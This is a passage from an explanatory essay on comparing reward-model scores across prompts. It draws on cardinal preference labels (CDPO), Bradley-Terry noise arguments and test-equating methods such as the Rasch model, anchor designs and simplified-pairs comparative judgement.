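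In their general proof, Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer's preferences between whole models and assume that these satisfy the standard axioms of expected-utility theory (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). It follows that some function r(x, y) gives each response y to a prompt x a value, and that the developer prefers whichever model has the higher expected value summed over all prompts. This value already includes the prompt's importance. A preference between two responses to the same prompt is a preference between two models that differ only on that prompt. Two developers can agree on all such preferences and still disagree about which model is better overall, so no algorithm can always find the best model from ordinal labels.

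The theorem matters only when a developer has to make trade-offs. If A were at least as good as B on every prompt, or if the developer could build a model with A's health answer and B's letter, the labels would be enough. To check whether real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27 of them ended with a higher loss than they started with. This is weak evidence of a conflict between prompts, because wrong labels or poor generalisation could also have raised the loss.

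The paper also shows that even complete knowledge of a developer's preferences between models determines r only up to a r(x, y) + b(x), where a is a positive constant shared by all prompts and b(x) is any offset that depends only on the prompt. Whitfill and Slocum's remedy, asking how much better one response is than another, can therefore determine how to trade improvements on different prompts against each other, but not whether "42" is better than the proof.

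### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum used money to measure how much better one response was than another. They hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and collected more than 25,000 judgements on pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and a data set published by Anthropic. The labellers chose the better response and entered the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. For some judgements, they instead measured the improvement against a reference improvement worth 1.

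In one pair, the prompt asked for common data structures. One response explained several, and the other was a spreadsheet error message. The labeller valued the difference at 6.34. In another pair, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal and informative, and the labeller valued the difference at 0.13.

The labellers did not actually pay the amounts they gave. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing a meta-analysis in which stated and real payments did not differ greatly. The labellers also had no fixed budget to divide among prompts, although the paper's opening figure describes one. The conclusion lists such a budget as future work. The labellers reported that giving an amount took 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing.

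Training replaces the usual loss with a squared error. If w is the payment for moving from response y to response y′, the loss is

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

Cardinal DPO (CDPO) applies this loss to DPO's implicit reward. At the start of training, the implicit reward gap between any two responses is zero, so DPO weights every pair equally, while CDPO weights each pair in proportion to w. Under CDPO, the data-structures pair would have about 49 times as much influence as the nuclear-family pair.

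The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could say which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum fitted DPO to the labeller's choices on the three prompts and CDPO to the payments. Over 401 trials, CDPO was right 90 percent of the time and DPO 83 percent, counting either answer as right when the labeller was indifferent. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials. The labeller was indifferent in 12 of these, and in the other 36, CDPO favoured the preferred model 32 times and DPO 4 times.

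This is good evidence that people's payments predict their own trade-offs, but it does not test whether one person's payments are comparable with another's. Whitfill and Slocum also report that they piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so the measured advantage is probably too large.

In a second experiment, the labels came from a reward model that Whitfill and Slocum had fine-tuned from a released one on their payment data. CDPO used the size of the gaps between rewards, while DPO used only their signs. The CDPO model's average reward was 50 percent higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO model did after 14,000. But Whitfill and Slocum measured success on the same scale that they had used to train the CDPO model. The experiment shows that exact gap sizes are useful to a developer who has them, but it doesn't show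 that people can supply them.

The third experiment trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model, on the human payments:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
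| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better where more was at stake and worse on style, as its loss should cause. But the differences are small, and the paper gives no error bars. In the first row, both methods are barely better than chance, and CDPO's result ranged from 34 to 65 percent depending on β, the constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The two methods scored within half a point of each other on the knowledge and reasoning tests MMLU, TruthfulQA and AGIEval.

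### Do choice frequencies already measure the gap?

The impossibility theorem assumes that every label is correct. Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors are informative because they are more common when the gap between two answers is smaller. If the health-service developer judged each pair many times with Bradley-Terry noise, the correction (a gap of 10) would win 99.995 percent of the time and the better style (a gap of 1) 73 percent. For the writing-assistant developer, the figures would be 73 and 95 percent. The two data sets would then differ, so an algorithm could pick the right model for each developer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) make the same point in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. With many samples of each comparison from one set of utilities, the Bradley-Terry model recovers those utilities up to an additive constant.

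This argument requires the noise to have a known shape and the same spread on every prompt. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) states that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assumptions about the distribution of the noise. Annotators can be more consistent on some prompts than on others. Economists face a similar problem because some people's choices look more random than others'. They built models to separate these differences in randomness from differences in what people value, but *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) shows that none of these models can do so, despite many published claims that they can.

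Even with the same noise everywhere, consistency may be a poor measure of importance. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Annotators would choose the better response nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as about equal. A small difference in win rates could still separate them, since 99.9 percent means a gap of 6.9 and 99.99 percent means 9.2, but detecting that difference would take thousands of labels on each pair. The medical correction might also get the smaller gap, because annotators who aren't doctors may miss a wrong dose but would easily see a misspelling.

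Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley-Terry on statistical grounds. They say it implies that payments should follow a logistic distribution, whereas the payments they collected have a sharper peak and thinner tails. This argument fails because the model's logistic distribution describes the noise in judging a single pair and doesn't restrict how the gaps vary in size across pairs.

In practice, most pairs have only one label, so we can't observe how often judges prefer one response to the other. Reward models still learn something about the strength of preferences. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) generated items with known utilities, trained a small Bradley-Terry network on 50 comparisons, and correlated the sizes of its predicted gaps with the true ones. The correlation was 0.53 on average even when the simulated judges never made a mistake. Such judges always choose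 the better item, however small the gap, so the information about gap size must have come from the network's tendency to give similar items similar scores. However, any two items in this simulation could be compared, whereas same-prompt data only compares responses to the same prompt.

When labels come from many people, win rates also depend on both how strongly people feel and how much they disagree. If everyone prefers one response by a gap of 1, it wins 73 percent of the time. If, on another prompt, 73 percent of people prefer one response by 10 and the rest prefer the other by 10, the first response still wins 73 percent of the time, but the average gap is 4.6. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that fitting a single choice model to such a population gives a wrong estimate of average utility even with unlimited data. Gölz and colleagues calculate how large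 the loss can be when each person supplies one comparison. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and a full-point gap corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 5, then for any method there are cases where the best achievable average utility is 2.5 times what the method achieves.

### Other signs of strength

Some annotators already give graded labels, such as "slightly better" or "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats these as ordered categories, and its models predict a new comparison's category to within one level about 85 percent of the time. To use such labels for trade-offs, a developer must also assume that "much better" means the same difference in quality on a health question as on a birthday verse.

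Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, work out when knowing the strength of preferences could reveal a prompt's unit. In their model, each comparison has a known margin in reward points, and its score is the reward gap minus the margin, divided by the prompt's noise scale q. If the comparisons of A over B, B over C, and A over C each have a margin of 1, adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the unknown rewards and leaves −1/q, which gives q. If the third margin is 2 instead, the margins also cancel and q remains unknown. The margins determine q unless each response can be assigned a number so that every margin is the difference between its pair's numbers. This is always possible with a single pair, which is all that most prompts in their training data have, so q cannot be determined for those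 prompts. Annotators also supply only choices and strength labels, so the scores themselves would have to be estimated from these.

Annotators' response times are another clue, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Some people are faster than others, so Kaufmann and colleagues rank comparisons by speed only within groups, such as one annotator's answers. They then train the reward model to give larger gaps to faster choices. On the simulated data with error-free judges, this raised the correlation with the true gap sizes from 0.53 to 0.67. A ranking that includes pairs from several prompts provides direct evidence about which improvement is larger. But it provides no evidence about levels of quality, because each item is a difference between two responses.

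### What a payment measures

The amount people would pay for a correction distinguishes the spelling mistake from the medical error, which choice frequencies may not. But that amount also depends on how wealthy they are. Sunstein (2007), in *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare*, notes that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Two people who would benefit equally from a correction may therefore offer very different sums. Fleurbaey and Hammitt, in *Right numeraire or the just weights*, describe the resulting bias towards the wealthy as widely recognised in cost-benefit analysis. Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, discuss weights meant to correct it.

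Whitfill and Slocum correct for differences in scale between labellers by dividing each labeller's payments by their standard deviation. If one labeller always offers ten times as much as another for the same improvement, this removes the difference. But it can also remove real differences between prompts. Suppose one labeller judges health questions and offers $10, $20 and $30, while another judges birthday verses and offers $1, $2 and $3. After the division, both have offered 1, 2 and 3. Whitfill and Slocum justify the step with their result that multiplying r by a constant changes nothing, but that result applies only when the same constant is used for every labeller. Assigning prompts to labellers at random would largely prevent the problem. No two labellers judged the same pair in the training data, so we can't tell from those payments whether their scales agree. On a small separate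 set, agreement between labellers was about 67 percent.

The labellers were also not the people who had asked the questions. A student without children who puts a price on an answer about a toddler's medicine dose has to imagine being the parent, or will offer very little for an answer they can't use. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns the preferences of a single developer, who may care about the parent, the company's reputation and how often such questions come up. The amount a labeller offers for one answer need not reflect any of these.

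Payments could also put levels on a common scale if the alternative were the same for every prompt. A labeller could say how much each response is worth compared with getting no answer, as in the last column of the table above. "42" would then be worth a cent and the proof $15, and a response that gave the parent a dangerous dose would have a negative value. This assumes that getting no answer is equally good for every prompt. The scale would also still measure what answers are worth, so a flawless sum would rank below a flawed proof.

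## How do examination researchers separate a task's difficulty from the quality of the work?

Examination boards compare answers to different questions every year. They write a new paper for each sitting so that candidates can't learn the questions in advance, and some papers turn out harder than others. Universities and employers still want a grade to mean the same thing whichever paper a candidate sat.

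Marks alone can't show how much harder one test is than another. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, gives the example of a 40-question test on which the average mark rises from 27 one year to 30 the next. Because both the questions and the candidates have changed, the new test may be three marks easier, the new candidates may be three marks better, or they may be five marks better on a test that is two marks harder. Testing a million more candidates would make both averages more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. If every candidate answers a different question, any low mark could reflect a weak candidate or a hard question, and collecting more such marks wouldn't show which.

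Reward scores add one more unknown, the offset that the reward model gives each prompt. If the responses to one prompt average 1.2 and the responses to another average 2.9, the first prompt may be harder, a weaker language model may have answered it, or its offset may be lower.

Kolen points out that converting marks to adjust for difficulty, so that every sitting has the same average, say 50, helps anyone who sits the test alongside weaker candidates. If the August candidates are better than the February ones, an applicant would gain by choosing February. Centring each prompt's reward scores on zero has the same flaw when different language models answered different prompts, because an average answer from a strong model then gets the same score as an average answer from a weak one.

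### Ability minus difficulty

Most modern methods build on a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each candidate an ability B and each question a difficulty D, and assumes that

log-odds of a correct answer = B − D

The chance of a correct answer is therefore σ(B − D). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the candidate playing against the question.

Suppose the candidates are two language models, M and N, which can attempt the same question many times. M answers only question 1 and succeeds 73 percent of the time, for log-odds of 1. N answers only question 2 and succeeds 27 percent of the time, for log-odds of −1. The two-point gap may arise because N is weaker, because question 2 is harder, or from any mix of the two. Now suppose M also attempts question 2 and succeeds half the time.

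| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | 73% (log-odds 1) | 50% (log-odds 0) |
| Model N | no attempts | 27% (log-odds −1) |

Both entries in the top row are for M, so the drop of 1 between them measures how much harder question 2 is than question 1. Both entries in the right-hand column are for question 2, so the drop of 1 there measures how much weaker N is than M. The Rasch model therefore predicts log-odds of 0, or a 50 percent chance of success, for the empty cell, N on question 1. Measuring N's actual success rate there would test the Rasch model. If N succeeded 90 percent of the time, it would be better than M on question 1 and worse on question 2, and a single ability for each candidate could not describe the results.

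Adding 5 to both abilities and both difficulties would not change these percentages, so one constant can still be chosen freely, as it could when cross-prompt comparisons joined clusters of responses. Larger tables also have to be connected in the same way, with a chain of attempts linking every candidate and every question.

The Rasch model also shows what same-prompt comparisons throw away. Suppose two candidates with abilities B₁ and B₂ attempt the same question and exactly one of them succeeds. The odds that it was the first are

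e^(B₁ − D) / e^(B₂ − D) = e^(B₁ − B₂)

This is again the Bradley-Terry model, and the task's difficulty has cancelled out. The information about difficulty was in the cases where both candidates succeeded or both failed. Similarly, an annotator who reports only which of two responses is better doesn't record whether both were excellent or both were hopeless.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The formula for a score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α varies by benchmark. The data don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so the researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale,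 GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Two models can be compared on the scale even if they were never scored on the same benchmark.

The method has two weaknesses that would also arise with prompts. Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models failed them almost completely. It also mispredicted the scores of some models with uneven abilities. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, much like model N in the imagined case above.

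### When judges mark the answers

The Rasch model assumes that an answer is right or wrong. Essays and dives need judges, and some judges are stricter than others. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, therefore added the judge's severity, C, as a third term:

log-odds of a rating rather than the one below it = B − D − C − F

In this model, which researchers call the many-facet Rasch model, F is the difficulty of moving from the lower of the two ratings to the higher one. F can differ between pairs of ratings, since moving from "average" to "above average" may be harder than moving from "poor" to "below average".

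Linacre and colleagues applied it to a certification examination for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen judges rated 287 candidates on 15 tasks, using a scale from 0 to 3. Three judges rated five tasks each for every candidate, and the organisers rotated the judges so that each one eventually rated every task. All the judges were thoroughly trained, but their severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51. When a judge of average severity would be equally likely to award a 2 or a 3, the strictest judge would choose the 3 in 38 percent of cases and the most lenient in 59 percent.

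These differences could decide who passed. One candidate scored 25 points out of 45 and another scored 33, but after the correction for severity their estimated abilities were 0.43 and 0.41, too close to tell apart given a standard error of about 0.27. A pass mark of 30 points would have failed the first candidate and passed the second because of the judges each happened to get.

Rotating the judges among tasks made the correction possible. If one judge had rated everybody's work on the first task and another had rated everybody's work on the second, a low average could have come from a hard task or a strict judge, and the data would have determined only the sum D + C. A reward model trained on same-prompt comparisons is like a panel with a different judge for each prompt, where the prompt's offset is the judge's leniency. A developer can't rotate these judges as an examination board can,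 because each offset is tied to its prompt.

Collecting more ratings doesn't help if they don't connect the judges. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes compares several plans for four judges and ten candidates. In one plan, all four judges rate a single candidate and divide the other nine among themselves, which is enough to put everyone on one scale. Another plan collects more ratings, but judges 1 and 2 share one set of candidates while judges 3 and 4 share a different set. If judge 1 gives lower ratings than judge 3, no one can tell from the ratings whether judge 1 is stricter or judge 1's candidates are weaker. Eckes also describes a real writing test in which one of 18 judges re-marked two essays from each of the other judges' sets. Without that judge, the panel would have split into three unconnected groups.

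A severity term can correct for a judge who marks everyone down, but not for one who ranks candidates wrongly. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that the model assumes better candidates are more likely to pass with every judge, however strict.

### Three ways to link two papers

Test researchers use the term "linking" for any method that puts marks from different tests on one scale. They reserve "equating" for the strictest kind, which makes marks from the tests interchangeable. Kolen describes three common ways to collect the data.

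The simplest method is to give both papers to the same candidates. If they average 72 out of 100 on paper 1 and 77 out of 100 on paper 2, paper 2 is five marks easier. This assumes that sitting one paper doesn't affect performance on the other. Candidates may tire or improve with practice, so half of them usually take the papers in the opposite order. Moses (2025) notes in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a chapter of a standard handbook, that the correlation between candidates' marks on the two papers also helps to check whether the papers measure the same thing.

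Boards can also hand out the two papers alternately in the same room. Each candidate then sits only one paper, and the difference between the averages again measures the difference in difficulty if the two groups are equally able. Alternating the papers makes this likely, but the groups will differ a little by chance, so this design needs more candidates.

If the two groups take their papers on different dates, they may differ in ability, so the board needs anchor questions that appear in both papers. Suppose group A averages 72 on paper 1, group B averages 77 on paper 2, and the papers share 20 questions. Group A gets 65 percent of the shared questions right and group B gets 75 percent. Group B seems to be ten points better but scored only five points higher on its own paper, which suggests that paper 2 is five marks harder. If the same candidates had taken both papers, these averages would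 have suggested that paper 2 was easier. Kolen calls the reasoning from shared questions a considerable oversimplification and adds that a full analysis could reverse its conclusion.

The anchors have to represent the papers. In another of his examples, group A gets 70 percent of type I questions and 80 percent of type II questions right, while group B gets 80 and 70 percent. On a paper with equal numbers of each type, both groups average 75 percent. If three-quarters of the anchors are type I, group A gets 72.5 percent of them right and group B gets 77.5 percent, so group B wrongly looks better. Moses repeats a long-standing rule that the anchor should have at least 20 questions or make up at least 20 percent of the test. Sinharay and Holland (2025), in *The Missing Data Assumptions of the Neat Design*, treat the design as one with data missing on purpose, because nobody in group A took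 paper 2 and nobody in group B took paper 1. Even with a good anchor, every method has to rely on an assumption about the marks they would have earned.

These assumptions hold up well in ordinary examinations. In *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, Benton and Carroll (2025) took 1,000 real examinations, each with at least 5,000 candidates, and split each into two papers that shared some questions. Every candidate had answered all the questions, so Benton and Carroll could calculate the true relationship between the two papers. They then tested how well 69 methods recovered it from between 50 and 2,000 candidates per paper. Many methods were about equally accurate, and a version of the Rasch model that allows for partly correct answers was a good default. But each pair of papers came from one examination in one subject, which makes linking them much easier than linking arithmetic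 prompts to requests for proofs would be.

All three designs have counterparts for language models:

| Examinations | Prompts | What the prompt version assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The same candidates take both papers | One language model answers every prompt | The model is equally able on every kind of prompt |
| Equivalent groups take one paper each | Developers assign prompts at random to a pool of models or human writers | The writers assigned to different kinds of prompt are equally able on average |
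| Both papers contain the same anchor questions | Annotators compare responses to every prompt with the same fixed anchor responses | Annotators apply the same standard to an anchor whichever prompt's response is beside it |

The first is the easiest to use with a language model, because a model that starts each prompt afresh doesn't get tired or improve with practice. Developers can subtract the model's average score on each prompt from the other scores for that prompt, which is called reference centring. Like equating, this removes the prompt's real difficulty along with the arbitrary offset. That suits an examination board, which wants to measure the candidates. It also suits a developer who wants responses that are good given the prompt's difficulty, but not a service that needs acceptable answers, because a typical answer to a very hard question may be wrong.

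Moses lists several requirements for equating, and two are useful here. First, the link should be the same whichever group of candidates researchers use to estimate it. A developer could check this by repeating the exercise with a second reference model. If proofs come out two points harder than poems with one model and equally hard with the other, no single number describes the difference. Second, it should not matter to candidates which test they take. A language model that is good at arithmetic and bad at verse would score much higher on an arithmetic test than on a verse test, even if the two were equally hard on average. Kolen stresses that equating adjusts for differences in difficulty, not content. Schools often report tests for eight-year-olds and twelve-year-olds on one scale without treating the tests as interchangeable.

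The third design requires people, or another judge that can compare responses across prompts. Scoring a fixed anchor response with the reward model won't work, because the anchor belongs to its own prompt and gets the same score every time, which gives no information about any other prompt's offset. But if annotators prefer response A1 to the anchor 50 percent of the time and response B1 to the anchor 73 percent of the time, then B1 is one point better than A1 under the Bradley-Terry model, even though nobody compared them directly.

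### Simplified pairs

Sometimes two exam papers have no candidates or questions in common. Benton, Cunningham and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the simplified pairs method of standard maintaining to statistical equating*, describe a way to link such papers through expert judgement. Each judge sees a script (one candidate's answers) from each paper, without the marks, and decides which is the better performance, allowing for the difficulty of the questions. Examiners have already marked all the scripts, so the judges' decisions are needed only to work out which mark on one paper is equivalent to which mark on the other.

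Let d be the mark of the script from paper B minus the mark of the script from paper A. Logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes, estimates two numbers, b₀ and b₁, in the formula

P(script from B wins) = σ(b₀ + b₁d)

The two scripts are equally likely to win when b₀ + b₁d = 0, which gives

d = −b₀ / b₁

This value of d is the estimated difference in difficulty. Suppose b₀ is −0.6 and b₁ is 0.2. When the marks are equal, the script from paper B wins with probability σ(−0.6), or 35 percent. It needs 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 extra marks for an even chance of winning, so paper B is three marks easier. If a grade required 50 marks on paper A, it should require 53 on paper B. A negative d would mean paper B was harder.

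Benton and colleagues illustrate the method with two sociology papers marked out of 75. Five judges compared 289 pairs, and d was −2.6, which made paper B nearly three marks harder. Although each judge received a random selection of pairs, one preferred the script from paper B in 45 percent of them and another in 67 percent. The estimate averages the judges' differing opinions about how hard the questions were. If their choices had hardly depended on the marks, b₁ would have been close to zero and −b₀ / b₁ could have taken almost any value. Benton and colleagues call this outcome "flatlining" and treat it as a complete failure of the method.

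The difference in difficulty between two exam papers may also vary along the range of marks. When researchers allowed for this, a mark of 32 on paper A matched about 27 on paper B, while 53 matched about 53. Paper B seemed harder for weak candidates but not for strong ones, though the uncertainty was large enough that a constant difference of three marks remained plausible over most of the range. The corresponding problem in a reward model is that one point of reward may represent a different amount of quality on different prompts.

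Earlier methods fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the judges' decisions, which requires a connected set of comparisons and ten or more judgements of each script. Simplified pairs needs neither, because the marks show how far apart two scripts from the same paper are. Each script can therefore appear in just one pair. In *Comparative Judgement for Linking Two Existing Scales*, Benton simulated two tests whose difficulty differed by exactly four marks. With new scripts in every pair, 300 judgements estimated this difference about as precisely as 1,500 judgements that reused the same 100 scripts.

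A developer could use reward scores instead of marks. If the reward model's gaps within each prompt are right, and annotators are as consistent across prompts as within them, b₁ will be 1 and −b₀ will be the difference between the two offsets. Take the sum, with a score of 3.1, and the incomplete proof, with a score of 2.4. If annotators were equally likely to prefer either kind of answer when the sum scored 2 points more, the sum's lead of 0.7 would be 1.3 points short of an even split, and annotators would prefer it only 21 percent of the time.

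This would be hard to do for every prompt. An examination paper has hundreds or thousands of scripts, while a prompt in a preference data set may have only two responses. At 300 judgements per link, linking all 33,000 InstructGPT prompts would take about 10 million judgements. Estimating one difference between all arithmetic prompts and all requests for proofs would be feasible, but the offsets within each category would remain unknown.

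Very easy prompts, such as 17 + 25, are also a problem because nearly every answer is perfect. Benton and colleagues leave out scripts with full marks because judges have no obvious basis for choosing between two perfect performances.

The method also depends on the judges' ability to allow for difficulty. In *Evaluating the simplified pairs method of standard maintaining using comparative judgement*, Benton and Gill (2021) found that judges came close to the results of statistical equating in English literature and mathematics but misjudged which science paper was harder. *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?* considers an alternative in which experts compare the difficulty of the questions.

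### Questionnaires that compare only within a person

Designers of personality tests have a similar problem. People tend to agree with every flattering statement about themselves, so some questionnaires make them choose which of two statements fits better, such as "I finish what I start" or "I make friends easily". The traditional scoring gives one point to the trait behind the chosen statement, so after 20 pairs everyone has 20 points in total. Someone who is extremely conscientious and very sociable can get the same scores as someone who is below average on both traits, if the gap between the traits is the same. The scores show which trait is stronger in each person, but not which of two people is more sociable. In this comparison, a person corresponds to a prompt and the statements correspond to responses.

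Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares developed a way around this in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (2011), based on Thurstone's model of comparisons. They assume that each statement has a certain appeal to a person:

appeal = μ + λη + noise

The person's level of the trait is η, the statement's general attractiveness is μ, and λ measures how strongly the statement reflects the trait. The person chooses the statement with more appeal. If λ is 1 for both statements in a pair, the choice depends on the difference between the person's two traits, η₁ − η₂, and the overall level cancels. Another pair might set "I finish what I start" against "I keep to myself at parties". The second statement reflects a lack of sociability, so its λ is −1, and the choice depends on the sum η₁ + η₂. If a person's answers imply a difference of 1 and a sum of 3, the two traits must be 2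 and 1.

The model can therefore compare people, as long as the statements reflect the traits in different ways and each statement works the same way for everyone. But reversed statements are often less flattering, which makes it easier for people to fake their answers. The method can't recover a prompt offset, because the offset adds the same amount to every response to that prompt and no response serves as a reversed statement.

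Anchoring vignettes are meant to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King et al., 2004) tested them in surveys in China and Mexico, where people rated how much say they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher than Mexican respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for 71 years. Respondents in both countries also rated the influence of characters in the same short stories. Measured against their ratings of these characters, the Mexican respondents had more influence than the Chinese respondents.

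For example, one respondent may rate herself 4 and a character 5, while another rates himself 3 and the same character 2. Her self-rating is higher, but she puts herself below the character and he puts himself above, so he has more influence. The correction assumes that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the characters and everyone understands the stories in the same way.

Developers could use this method to correct for strict and lenient annotators by having all of them rate the same few responses. Correcting for differences between prompts is harder, because each prompt would need its own anchor response and developers would have to know that all the anchors were equally good. Finding equally good anchors for 17 + 25 and for the theorem takes the same kind of judgement as deciding whether "42" is better than the incomplete proof.

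## Can judges allow for difficulty when they compare answers to different questions?

When researchers know how much harder one paper is than another, they can use simplified pairs to measure how far judges allow for difficulty. If paper B is five marks harder than paper A, judges who fully allow for this will be evenly split when the script from paper B has five fewer marks than the script from paper A. Judges who just count correct answers will be evenly split when the two scripts have equal marks. If judges are evenly split when the paper B script has three fewer marks, they have allowed for three-fifths of the extra difficulty.

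Examination researchers have long doubted that judges allow enough for difficulty. Good and Cresswell (1988), in *Grade awarding judgements in differentiated examinations*, studied examinations that included easier and harder papers in the same subject. Senior examiners, known as awarders, decided how many marks each grade required. In general, a higher proportion of candidates reached each grade boundary on the easier papers, which suggests that the awarders hadn't lowered the boundaries enough on the harder ones. For example, if all candidates score 15 marks lower on the hard paper but the awarders lower the boundary only from 60 to 50, a candidate who would score 62 on the easy paper scores 47 on the hard one and misses the grade.

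Different teams of awarders set much the same standards for the examination as a whole, so a few eccentric teams can't explain the pattern. Good and Cresswell thought awarders were probably applying standards meant for complete examinations to papers that covered only part of the syllabus. They recommended that boards also consider statistics on candidates' answers.

*Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (Curcin and Lee, 2025) gives two reasons for caution about this evidence. The statistical predictions used as a benchmark may have been wrong, and the awarders judged whether each script deserved a grade instead of comparing scripts with each other. A better test would use direct comparisons and exam papers whose relative difficulty researchers already know.

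### Three experiments with a known answer

Researchers at Cambridge ran three such tests, using papers that the same candidates had sat. Benton and colleagues tried simplified pairs on two English literature essay questions, one about a J. B. Priestley play and one about a George Orwell novel. For *Does comparative judgement of scripts provide an effective means of maintaining standards*, Benton, Leech and Hughes (2020) split a 100-mark mathematics examination into two 50-mark halves, mostly by taking alternate pages. The third test used two 60-mark chemistry papers from one science qualification.

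In every experiment, experienced examiners compared 50 pairs of scripts each. They had the mark schemes but couldn't see the marks. The table gives differences in difficulty as percentages of the maximum mark.

| | English literature | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates who took both papers | 145 | 16,345 | 10,043 |
| Judges | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Pairs of scripts | 300 | 300 | 250 |
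| How much harder the second paper was, from candidates' marks | 9.3% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| How much harder it was, from judges' choices | 11.9% | 6.8% | −2.2% |
| 95% interval for the judges' figure | 6.8 to 17.0% | 4.8 to 8.6% | −5.5 to 1.2% |

The mathematics judges allowed for about two-thirds of the difference in difficulty. The second half was 5.0 marks harder, and their choices implied a difference of 3.4 marks, an error of 1.6 marks out of 50. All six judges adjusted in the right direction. When two half-scripts had the same mark, the judges chose the one from the harder half about 80 percent of the time. But the interval around their estimate excludes the true difference, and Benton, Leech and Hughes expect that even with more judges or scripts, the result would differ slightly from that of equating.

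If two performances were equally good after correcting for difficulty, we estimate that this error would lead judges to choose the one on the easier half about 65 percent of the time. The estimate uses a logistic curve on which the performance on the harder half has an 80 percent chance of being chosen when marks are equal and a 50 percent chance when it has 3.4 marks fewer. At 5 marks fewer, the gap at which the two are equally good after the correction, its chance is about 35 percent.

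In science, the judges' choices implied that the second paper was 1.3 marks easier than the first, when it was actually 5.4 marks harder, an error of 6.7 marks out of 60. Three of the five judges made choices implying that it was between one and four marks easier, one that it was about 2.5 marks harder, and one that there was almost no difference. Because of a coding error, the scripts from the harder paper averaged about 4.5 marks less than the others. This is close to the true difference in difficulty, so the two sets of scripts were about equally good, allowing for difficulty, but the judges chose the script from the harder paper only 33 percent of the time.

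The two mathematics halves came from one examination, while the chemistry papers covered different topics. Some mathematics judges matched questions in the two halves by difficulty or by the skills they required. Matching questions was harder in science, where one judge complained that the papers rarely tested the same objectives with questions worth similar marks. When researchers asked which paper was harder, four of the six mathematics judges answered correctly. Only one of the five science judges did, and three thought the papers equally demanding.

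Curcin and Lee also question the science benchmark, because equating assumes that two exam papers test largely the same things. Candidates may have learned the first paper's topics better, and judges couldn't have known this from reading the questions. Prompts for a language model usually differ in content at least as much as the chemistry papers did, so the science result is probably the more relevant one.

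The literature experiment comes closest to a comparison between prompts, because each script was a single essay answering a single question. The judges overestimated the difference by 2.6 percentage points, and the true difference is well within their interval. However, they may not have needed to allow for difficulty. Candidates could have scored lower on the Orwell question because it led them to write worse essays, or because examiners marked those essays more strictly. If the marking was stricter, judges who ignored the questions and chose the better essay would also have favoured Orwell essays at equal marks.

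An annotator for a reward model who simply chooses the better response can help to correct a low prompt offset, just as these judges may have corrected strict marking. Allowing for difficulty is a separate task because the annotator must give credit for attempting something hard.

### Smaller differences between real papers

The Cambridge researchers deliberately chose papers of unequal difficulty, but papers from consecutive years usually differ less. *A summary of OCR's pilots of the use of Comparative Judgement* (Benton, Gill and colleagues, 2022) reports 13 trials at the English examination board OCR. In each trial, judges compared scripts from two sittings of the same examination, and the researchers used the judges' choices to recommend grade boundaries for the later sitting. The recommended boundaries ranged from 8 percent of the maximum mark below the actual ones to 8 percent above,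 and averaged 1 percent below. Six of the 36 actual boundaries fell outside the 95 percent interval around the recommended boundary, none by more than two marks.

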